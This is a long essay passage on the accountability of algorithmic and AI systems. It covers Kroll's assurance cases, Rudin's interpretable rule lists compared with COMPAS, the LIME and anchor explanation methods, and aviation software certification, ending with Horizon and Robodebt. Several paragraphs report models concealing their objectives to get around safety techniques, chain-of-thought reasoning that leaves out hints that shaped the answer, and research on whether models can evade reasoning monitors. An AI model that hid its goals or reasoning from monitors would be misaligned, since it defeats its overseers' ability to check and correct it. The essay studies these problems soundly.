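Kroll's remedy for opacity starts before a system is built, with developers writing down what it must do. Engineers in safety-critical fields start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, aircraft designers might require that moving a control always moves the corresponding surface on the wing, and therefore fit several actuators in case one fails.

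Developers would also record who chose the requirements, what they assumed about the data, and which alternatives they rejected and why. They would test the system against its specification before release and keep measuring it afterwards, since changes in the world may make the original assumptions false. In some industries, developers assemble this material into an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

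At the second bank, the file would have to include a reason for thinking that six past borrowers resemble future applicants. A convincing reason is hard to imagine, and having to write one down might have stopped the bank from using the threshold.

If the bank went ahead anyway, Kroll would like the law to treat this like professional malpractice in other fields. To win, the applicant would have to show that the bank would not have refused her if it had acted more responsibly, not just that she would have repaid the loan. The recorded assumptions, or their absence, would be her best evidence.

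A certificate gives the public an outsider's conclusion, but the reasons may stay in a confidential report. Kroll wants the reasons themselves, and he wants responsibility to remain with whoever deploys the system. The difference would matter most in court. Gryz and Rojszczak would let a certificate count in the company's favour. Under a malpractice rule, the court would decide whether the company had adequate grounds, and a certificate would be at most one of them.

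The approaches can still be combined. An assurance case needs a sceptical expert to read it, and few loan applicants have that expertise. Kroll accepts that governance bodies may check a system on behalf of its users. A certifier who examined the bank's file and published the main assumptions in it would provide much of what he asks for.

His proposal has a serious gap, which he acknowledges. In 2018 the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored", and courts have little to apply under a malpractice rule until somebody answers it. Good records also achieve nothing if the authorities do not act on them or the penalties are trivial. Pasquale notes that the US Federal Trade Commission promoted a $22.5 million penalty against Google as a record, though it amounted to about four hours of the company's revenue.

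### Whether ordinary software hides more

Learned systems might even have an advantage over programmed ones if what matters is what developers know and outsiders don't. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, argues that ordinary software puts outsiders at the greater disadvantage. The programmers of a large conventional system may not foresee every interaction between its parts, but they understand the logic they wrote, while an outsider faces a mass of unfamiliar code. The developers of a large neural network, like outsiders, cannot read its parameters. But they do know how they collected the data, how they chose and configured the model, and which features they specified, which outsiders do not.

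Lo thinks an auditor could close much of this gap. Companies usually train large models on server farms, separately from the software in which the models later run, so an audit could focus on the training. The training code is relatively short because most of the complicated functions come from standard libraries, so a small team could review it, along with the collection and cleaning of the data. A large conventional program needs many more reviewers and may not get them even when its code is public.

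The argument works well for the second bank. Its procedure is a few lines long, and an auditor given the procedure and the six records would know as much about the threshold as the bank does. The argument is weaker for a frontier model. The training code may be quick to read, but nobody can read all the data. The developer can also query the model millions of times and compare it with earlier versions, and so may know far more than an outsider about how the model behaves, even though neither can interpret the weights.

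The argument also depends on compulsory audits. Lo doubts that the large technology companies would volunteer for them, because so much of their profit depends on data. He expects the companies to have trouble claiming trade secrecy, since the complexity is no longer in their code, but the data may be what they most want to protect. If the companies had no legal duty to admit auditors, outsiders would not know what the parameters mean or how the companies produced them.

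### Models without a single purpose

Kroll's approach is to judge a system by whether it is fit for its purpose, which is a clear enough test for a loan model. But a general-purpose language model may draft letters, write software and discuss medical symptoms. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, so there is no single specification to test it against.

The developers also say they do not know how their models work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but do not design the structure that results. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*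 (2025) similarly says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

A defender of Kroll could answer that some requirements apply whatever the purpose. For example, a developer might adopt the invariant that its model must never help anyone build a biological weapon. But it is hard to establish that the model will keep to it. According to Amodei, there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and the only way to find one is by trial. Nobody can yet predict a language model's behavior the way an aircraft engineer can work out what will happen if an actuator fails, so developers can show only that the model kept to the invariant in their tests.

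Testing is also a weak way to detect deception. Amodei likens it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, is less troubled. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, he says that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. In his view, filters can check a model's answers without anyone examining its inner workings, and the whole system's reliability in real conditions is what matters. The article borrows Kroll's phrase "fallacy of inscrutability" for the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate what they do not fully understand. Kroll himself is more concerned with power and with owners who use complexity as an excuse.

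Kapoor is probably right about common, easily recognised errors, but his answer is less reassuring about rare or concealed ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic was "less confident" than before in its assessment of an internal model. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities.

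In its October share prospectus, Anthropic warned that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warned that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and validate safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies have good legal reasons to mention everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the August report about particular tests.

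### Ignorance as a reason to hold back

On this view, developers who say they do not understand their models should not deploy them, because the admission is evidence that they lack adequate grounds for deployment.

Amodei accepts part of this. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work, and notes that opacity already keeps models out of some safety-critical and financial uses, including mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. However, he believes people can steer the technology's progress but cannot stop it. In 2025 he favoured more research and requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He opposed compulsory inspection of models' inner workings for the time being, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most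 model problems by 2027.

Developers sometimes hold back a model because of what they don't know about it. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. OpenAI had released versions of Astra by November. Anthropic said its internal Model 2 was an exploratory version that it never meant to release, so that model is not another example.

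Anthropic's staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily, including for coding and generating data. That is a use in Kroll's sense, and the company did judge the danger, rating the overall risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations "low", up from "very low". People can ask what evidence supports that rating, and who decided that this level of risk was acceptable, without being able to read the model's parameters.

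Kroll is right on this point, and the objection from general-purpose models does not undermine his argument. But he goes too far when he writes that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained", because the developers of the largest models cannot do this in any detail. They chose to build and release these models, but they have no way to make them transparent. A lender can avoid the problem by using a readable threshold, while the developer of a chatbot can at present only restrict it or accept that some of its behaviour will be unpredictable.

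Restricting every poorly understood model would be excessive. If a chatbot mistranslates a menu, the harm is small and the diner soon notices the mistake. It makes more sense to demand stronger grounds for relying on a model where a mistake would do serious harm or might go unnoticed. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to assess mortgages has given it a specific purpose, so it is reasonable to expect the bank to produce a specification and test results, whatever the model's developer knows.

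Liability is a weaker remedy for the most extreme risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A bank can compensate an applicant it wrongly refused, but a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so the demand for adequate grounds has to come before deployment.

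## The view that people should get models or explanations they can read

A bank that has to justify its model before using it could choose one that anyone can follow. Its customers would then have less need for a certifier, because they could see how the bank decides. If the bank uses a model too complicated to read, it could still explain its decision about each customer in terms she can understand. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are an acceptable substitute for readable models.

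### A rule list that matched COMPAS

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read, not black boxes with explanations attached. Her main example is COMPAS, the program behind Eric Loomis's risk score, which uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with the following list, which a computer learned from data:

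1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, tested lists of this kind on the records of 6,907 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. They divided the records into ten parts and, on each part, tested a list learned from the other nine. In predicting whether someone would face a new charge within two years, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The ten lists differed slightly from the one above. Seven had an upper age of 22 in the second rule, and the other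 three also had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25.

Neither result is impressive. About 46% of these people faced a new charge, so predicting that nobody would would have been right about 54% of the time. But the list performs as well as a commercial product and is short enough to fit on an index card.

The list is also much easier to criticise. Anyone can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record, and can ask whether a court should treat them differently. Readability does not make the list fair. Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly predicted reoffending far more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for the white defendants. Outsiders had to infer such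 causes from COMPAS's results.

The program that finds the lists looks for the lowest value of

(mistakes ÷ number of records) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005 and about 6,200 training records, another rule is worth adding only if it prevents at least 31 mistakes. This keeps the list short. The program also proves that no other list it could have built from the same conditions has a lower score. That is a certificate of a kind, and since the code and data are public, a sceptic can run the program again instead of trusting whoever issued it. The proof covers only the fit to past records, however. It has no bearing on whether age is a fair ground for detaining somebody.

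COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin's argument because it is not a learned system. Experts designed it from surveys, and she thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against large learned models. Angelino and colleagues provide some evidence about learned models, since their lists also matched forests of decision trees, which are learned.

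### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. She argues that it can never be completely faithful, since a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either model. This is somewhat overstated, because an engineer looking for general patterns can tolerate some error. But the objection is serious for a refused applicant, who has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

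A simple model that imitates another may always match its output and still give the wrong reason for it. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a simple model could reproduce many of a risk score's predictions from race alone. Its explanation would be that a man is high-risk because he is black, although the original program never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Even if she is right about the cause of the racial disparity, the disparity remains.

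Complicated models also make clerical errors harder to notice. If clerks enter 130 answers per form and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant can easily check his age and number of past offences, but he is unlikely to check 130 answers when he does not know how any of them affects his score.

Many people accept these drawbacks because they expect a black box to be more accurate. Rudin replies that there is often no significant difference in accuracy between black boxes and readable models when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income or age. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

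She suspects that this happens often because, when data are limited, many different models usually make about the same number of mistakes. A large enough collection of such models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible, but the simple model may still go unfound, because the search can be computationally hard and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

Companies also have little reason to look for readable models, since it is hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes that the law forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

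### Tasks with no readable model

A readable model can be longer than the COMPAS list. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, such as a recent missed payment and many troubled accounts. Any one ground is enough for refusal, so the bank can give an applicant a short, exactly true explanation by showing her only the one that applied to her.

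Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks the group built it from. A user can see which patches the network matched, and those matches determine the answer. But the network learned its measure of similarity from data, so the user may still wonder why it treats two patches as alike.

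No such list exists for open-ended conversation. The COMPAS list chooses between two answers using a few facts that already have names. A chatbot has to write whole paragraphs in reply to almost anything, and nobody knows how to write its behaviour as rules a person could follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, observe that almost no readable rule-based system suits text or images, because there are too many possible features. Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she had worked mainly on problems such as recidivism, credit and power-grid failures. Her argument is strong for those problems but offers little help to someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice.

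### A simple model around one decision

Sameer Singh's contribution to the project behind *AI for Everyone* was about explaining black boxes that nobody is going to replace. Kokuryo and colleagues report that he presented three forms of explanation: linear models, anchors and "counter examples". Anyone who can query the model can use all three without seeing inside it.

The linear form is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. A complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole but fairly simple in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Formally, the explanation of a case x is

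ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, g is a candidate simple model, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of features in the explanation. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) is the weight of each, which falls as the copy gets less like x.

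Suppose a bank's neural network estimates a 90% chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. Her file shows a missed payment and high debt. The table gives the network's estimates with each of these present or absent. The figures are invented, and the weight halves with each change to her file.

| Missed payment | High debt | Network's estimate | Bank's decision | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
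|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.90 | refuse | 1 | 0.88 |
| yes | no | 0.60 | refuse | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | 0.40 | lend | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| no | no | 0.28 | lend | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The linear model that fits best is

estimated chance of default = 0.20 + 0.44 (if there is a missed payment) + 0.24 (if debt is high)

The bank could tell the applicant that the missed payment counted most against her and that her debt also counted. This explanation is useful and roughly right, but it leaves out how the effect of debt depends on whether someone has missed a payment. The simple model adds 0.24 for high debt in every case, whereas the network adds 0.30 for someone who has missed a payment and only 0.12 for someone who has not.

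The numbers also depend on choices that the applicant never sees. If all four rows had equal weight, the contributions would be 0.41 and 0.21 instead of 0.44 and 0.24. With hundreds of features, LIME has to sample the possible copies at random, so a second run may give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines several such sources of uncertainty and warns users not to overlook them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the black box is very irregular even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user.

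### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a condition that settles the decision almost regardless of everything else. In the table, the missed payment is an anchor because the bank refuses the applicant whether or not her debt is high. High debt is not an anchor, since the bank lends to a person with high debt and no missed payment. LIME attributes a substantial share of the refusal to her debt, although paying it off would not have got her the loan.

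More exactly, a rule A is an anchor for a case x if A is true of x and

P( f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z ) ≥ τ

for altered copies z. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 0.95. Where several rules qualify, they prefer the one that applies to the most cases. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for a prediction of a bad loan. The method remains a common point of comparison for newer ones, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field.

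Anchors are least helpful in borderline cases. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, almost any change to his details altered the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age, occupation and marital status. It was accurate but showed little except that his case was close.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant in the table would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment, but she cannot change that now. Paying off her debt, which she might be able to do, would lower the estimate only to 0.60, so the bank would still refuse her.

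Rudin raises the related difficulty that a bank does not know which change an applicant would find easiest. Several changes would usually reverse a decision, and the best one to mention is the easiest for that applicant, which might be saving more money or finding a better-paid job. A counterfactual may also go out of date before she can act on it. The second bank could have told an applicant that she needed to earn 28,000, then retrained its model and refused her for earning less than 46,000.

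### What people want explained

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), including Brian Lim, complain that researchers often choose a type of explanation without showing that anyone would find it useful. They drew on philosophy and psychology to work out what people need. People mostly ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and they usually want to know why this happened instead of what they expected. Someone refused a loan therefore wants to know why she did not get it and how to get one next time. A list of weights, such as LIME produces, leaves her to work out both.

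Wang and colleagues tried out their ideas by designing a diagnostic tool for intensive care with 14 clinicians. A doctor's needs differ from a loan applicant's. Doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early and then notice only the evidence for it, so a good explanation might remind them how rare the disease is. The exercise was a first step in design and too small to show that such explanations improve diagnoses. A companion paper, *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), likewise recommends choosing the type of explanation according to what the user is trying to do.

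Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023) argue in *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* that a legally useful explanation concentrates on how much each fact about a person affected the decision. They think after-the-fact explanations suit this purpose well, though they repeat Rudin's warning that such explanations can mislead. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, leaves the choice of model to the organisation. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, it advises the organisation to consider whether its field calls for a readable model and, if it picks a black box, whether the added explanation tools are suitable.

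### Whether explanations help

Some of the most encouraging results come from Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no separate comparison group, and some students may have become suspicious simply because the researchers asked the same questions twice.

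Another of their experiments is more relevant to the public, because the participants were not experts. They saw explanations from two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first classifier scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on new web pages, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The first had learned to rely on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which happened to appear mostly in the atheist examples. Most participants correctly chose the second classifier, even though it had scored lower on the standard test. Other lay people then improved the first by deleting words that looked irrelevant, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds.

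Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors by asking 26 students to predict what a model would do in new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. With one LIME explanation of an income model, the students made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. With one anchor, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right, because they could tell when the anchor applied. After a second explanation of the same model, however, the LIME group was slightly more accurate.

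People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

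This result is a problem for Rudin as well as for LIME, because the model people could see inside was a readable one. It suggests that people in the middle of a task should not be the only safeguard. Readable models can still be useful, because an expert or a journalist can study one at leisure and publish its flaws.

Explanations from language models have a similar drawback. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

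The experiments suggest that explanations help lay people most when the fault is one they can recognise, such as a model's reliance on the snow behind a wolf. They help less when a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation. A developer can also deliberately make an explanation misleading.

### Reasons that language models write for themselves

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes what determined the answer. It still looks like the ideal explanation to a user, because it is in plain words and specific to the question.

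Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A user who read the reasoning would usually have found a plausible argument that didn't mention the hint.

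Both models date from early 2025, and later work is more encouraging about harder tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task required several steps, because they needed the written reasoning to work it out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to detect, and that most of the leading models tested could be monitored this way fairly well, but not perfectly.

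These findings are more useful to a monitor than to a user. A monitor who reads thousands of chains of reasoning can catch a lot of misbehaviour, even if some of it doesn't show up in the reasoning. A user with a single medical question cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether the answer came from the evidence or from a stray remark in her message.

### What still takes an expert

When a bank publishes a readable rule, applicants can do some of a certifier's work themselves. If the second bank publishes its threshold of 46,000 and then refuses an applicant who earns 47,000, she has evidence that it broke its own rule. Any other applicant can catch the bank in the same way, and none of them needs access to the model.

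She cannot tell from her own case whether 46,000 is a sensible threshold. That requires the records of many other borrowers and some knowledge of statistics. The expert need not be an official certifier, though. Once a rule and suitable data are public, any competent researcher can test the rule, as Angelino and colleagues did with theirs, and others can check the researcher's work. Rudin's proposed ban would also need experts, because someone other than the company selling the black box should establish whether an equally accurate readable model exists.

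Explaining a model after the fact leaves more work for experts. The applicant in the LIME example receives two numbers from the bank and cannot query the network to check them. Someone with access would have to rerun the method, measure how well the simple model fits, and check that the bank did not choose the most flattering settings. The explanation is still useful because it may reveal a mistake that only she would recognise, such as a payment recorded as missed that she actually made.

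For loans, bail and similar decisions, a readable model should usually be the first choice, and the outside expert can concentrate on its accuracy and fairness. Chatbot users have no such alternative, and the reasons a chatbot gives may leave out factors that influenced its answer. These users still depend on someone with better access and tools than they have.

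## Whether learned systems are harder to check than programmed ones

Kokuryo and colleagues base their case for certification on the contrast between written rules and behaviour learned from data. Lo replies that outsiders may understand ordinary software even less, which is a reason to test that contrast. Aviation is a good place to start, because its regulators have for decades required developers to account for their programs in detail and are now working out what to require of learned systems.

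### Certifying aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Developers first assign software a level based on how much harm its failure could do, from A if it could destroy the aircraft to E if it has no bearing on safety. They then have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

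Much of the work is tracing. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the four layers of a level A project: requirements for the whole system, high-level requirements for the software, low-level requirements, and the source code. Developers must be able to trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. According to NASA's software handbook, the downward trace exposes functions missing from the code, and the upward trace exposes code that no requirement calls for. Inspectors count such code as a fault even if it works.

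Airliners have spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift. In a simplified version, they may open only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. A programmer can write this rule in one line of code. An inspector can ask which requirement each of the three conditions serves, and who requested any extra condition she finds.

The tests must also exercise the structure of the code. At level C they have to run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests are enough for the spoilers:

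| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether there is weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but the inspector can skip the other four because she has read the line and knows that it contains nothing else. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but 21 tests may be enough to cover it.

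### Where the trace stops

Now suppose the aircraft also has a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The requirement is easy to state, but nobody can break it down into rules about pixels. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this is typical of the tasks for which engineers need neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that they want learned systems for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. For these tasks, there may be no programmed system that inspectors could check more easily.

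The downward trace therefore ends at the training procedure and a long list of weights. The upward trace fails too, because no requirement calls for any particular weight. DO-178C does cover numbers kept outside the code, such as those in a configuration file. Developers must either verify these numbers together with the program or test the program over their whole range. An inspector could apply this rule to the second bank's threshold of 46,000, but not to a billion weights.

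Structural coverage does not help either. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) lists it with tracing among the methods that do not carry over to neural networks. Much of a network's code only multiplies and adds, so it has no branches to test. A single photograph can run every line of that code, giving the tester complete coverage but showing only how the network handles that photograph.

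Zietsman quotes a report for the European regulator: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". He attributes the difficulty partly to randomness, which is misleading. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, but a network with fixed weights and no added randomness gives the same answer to the same image every time. The second bank's threshold is just as repeatable. The link is statistical because the evidence for it comes from success rates on samples, and no argument connects the individual weights to the requirement.

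### Learning assurance

In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wrote that learned models are harder to verify than rule-based software because of their complexity. It proposed to supplement the usual methods with "learning assurance", which would require developers to show that they had found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model performed at a specified level, and that it would continue to do so with new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

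A developer would first define the conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the runway finder, these might include light, weather and angle of approach. The developer would then show that the data were correct and represented those conditions, train the model, and test it on separate data. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, a 2025 paper on a chip design for such models, describes the process as W-shaped. The first V of the W covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers putting it on the aircraft's hardware and verifying it there. Developers would still rely heavily on DO-178C for the conventional software.

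This requires a lot of data. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the range of operating conditions contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the range into boxes and checking each. Three conditions with ten bands each make 1,000 boxes, and ten conditions make 10 billion. In the spoiler example, an extra condition could add as little as one test, but here it multiplies the number of boxes by ten. Even a test in every box would not prove that the model behaves the same way throughout each one.

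EASA concedes that developers may not always be able to open the black box far enough, and that they may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. At first, it will not accept models that learn from labelled examples for level A or B functions, or models that learn from unlabelled data for anything above level D. These limits match the engineering evidence fairly well. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have reconciled learned systems with conventional assurance up to level C in selected cases, including a system that classifies runway signs, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level. There is also little service record to consult. Commercial airliners carried no AI components when Luettig, Akhiat and Daw surveyed the field in *ML meets aerospace* (2024).

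The concept paper also mentions that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules. These applicants had strong reasons to use machine learning, the more powerful technique, so their choice is good evidence that written rules are easier to certify.

None of this was yet binding in autumn 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) issued a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason with symbols, and automation that may run without a person present. The industry's own standard for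 learned components, ED-324, was due in December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described it as a draft in October.

One of the proposed restrictions would have helped the second bank's customers. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a certified system may not keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process. A system certified with a threshold of 28,000 could not then move to 46,000 without going through that process.

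### MYCIN's answers

A person can also get an immediate answer from written rules. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and had about 500 rules. Under one of them, if a patient had bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the infection had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides*.

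When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that required it. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that led to it. These were the rules the program had actually used. Neither LIME nor a chatbot's written reasoning is guaranteed to show how the system reached its output.

MYCIN's rules were open to inspection, and its advice compared well with that of doctors. In a trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Ten cases is a very small sample, and doctors never used the program routinely, but the trial shows that a few hundred written rules could match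 medical faculty in a narrow field.

In 1983 William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, described a limit to the program's explanations. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains developing teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program, so a doctor who asked could see the rule but not its justification. The 0.7 in the *Bacteroides* rule was likewise an expert's estimate. Even so, a pharmacologist can judge the tetracycline rule from what she knows about the drug, whereas medical knowledge would not help anyone judge a weight of −0.0173 in a learned system.

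### Horizon and Robodebt

Doctors could check MYCIN's rules because its designers chose to display them. Most people who deal with programmed systems never see the rules, and this contributed to two public scandals.

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch usually had to cover it, and could be prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Sub-postmasters could see the total on the screen, but not the records at Fujitsu that might have explained it. Until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, English law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its output. Courts then presumed that a computer worked unless somebody produced evidence that it did not. Gryz and Rojszczak would give certified systems much the same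 advantage.

More than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010, wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000. In 2019, in a case brought by a group of sub-postmasters, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". By then, experts for both sides had studied Fujitsu's error records and agreed that there was strong evidence of at least 12 distinct bugs, and perhaps as many as 29, that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

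Horizon was a large and complicated system, but Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division. Between 2015 and 2019 the government divided a welfare recipient's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. If that average exceeded the income the person had reported while on benefits, the government could demand money back.

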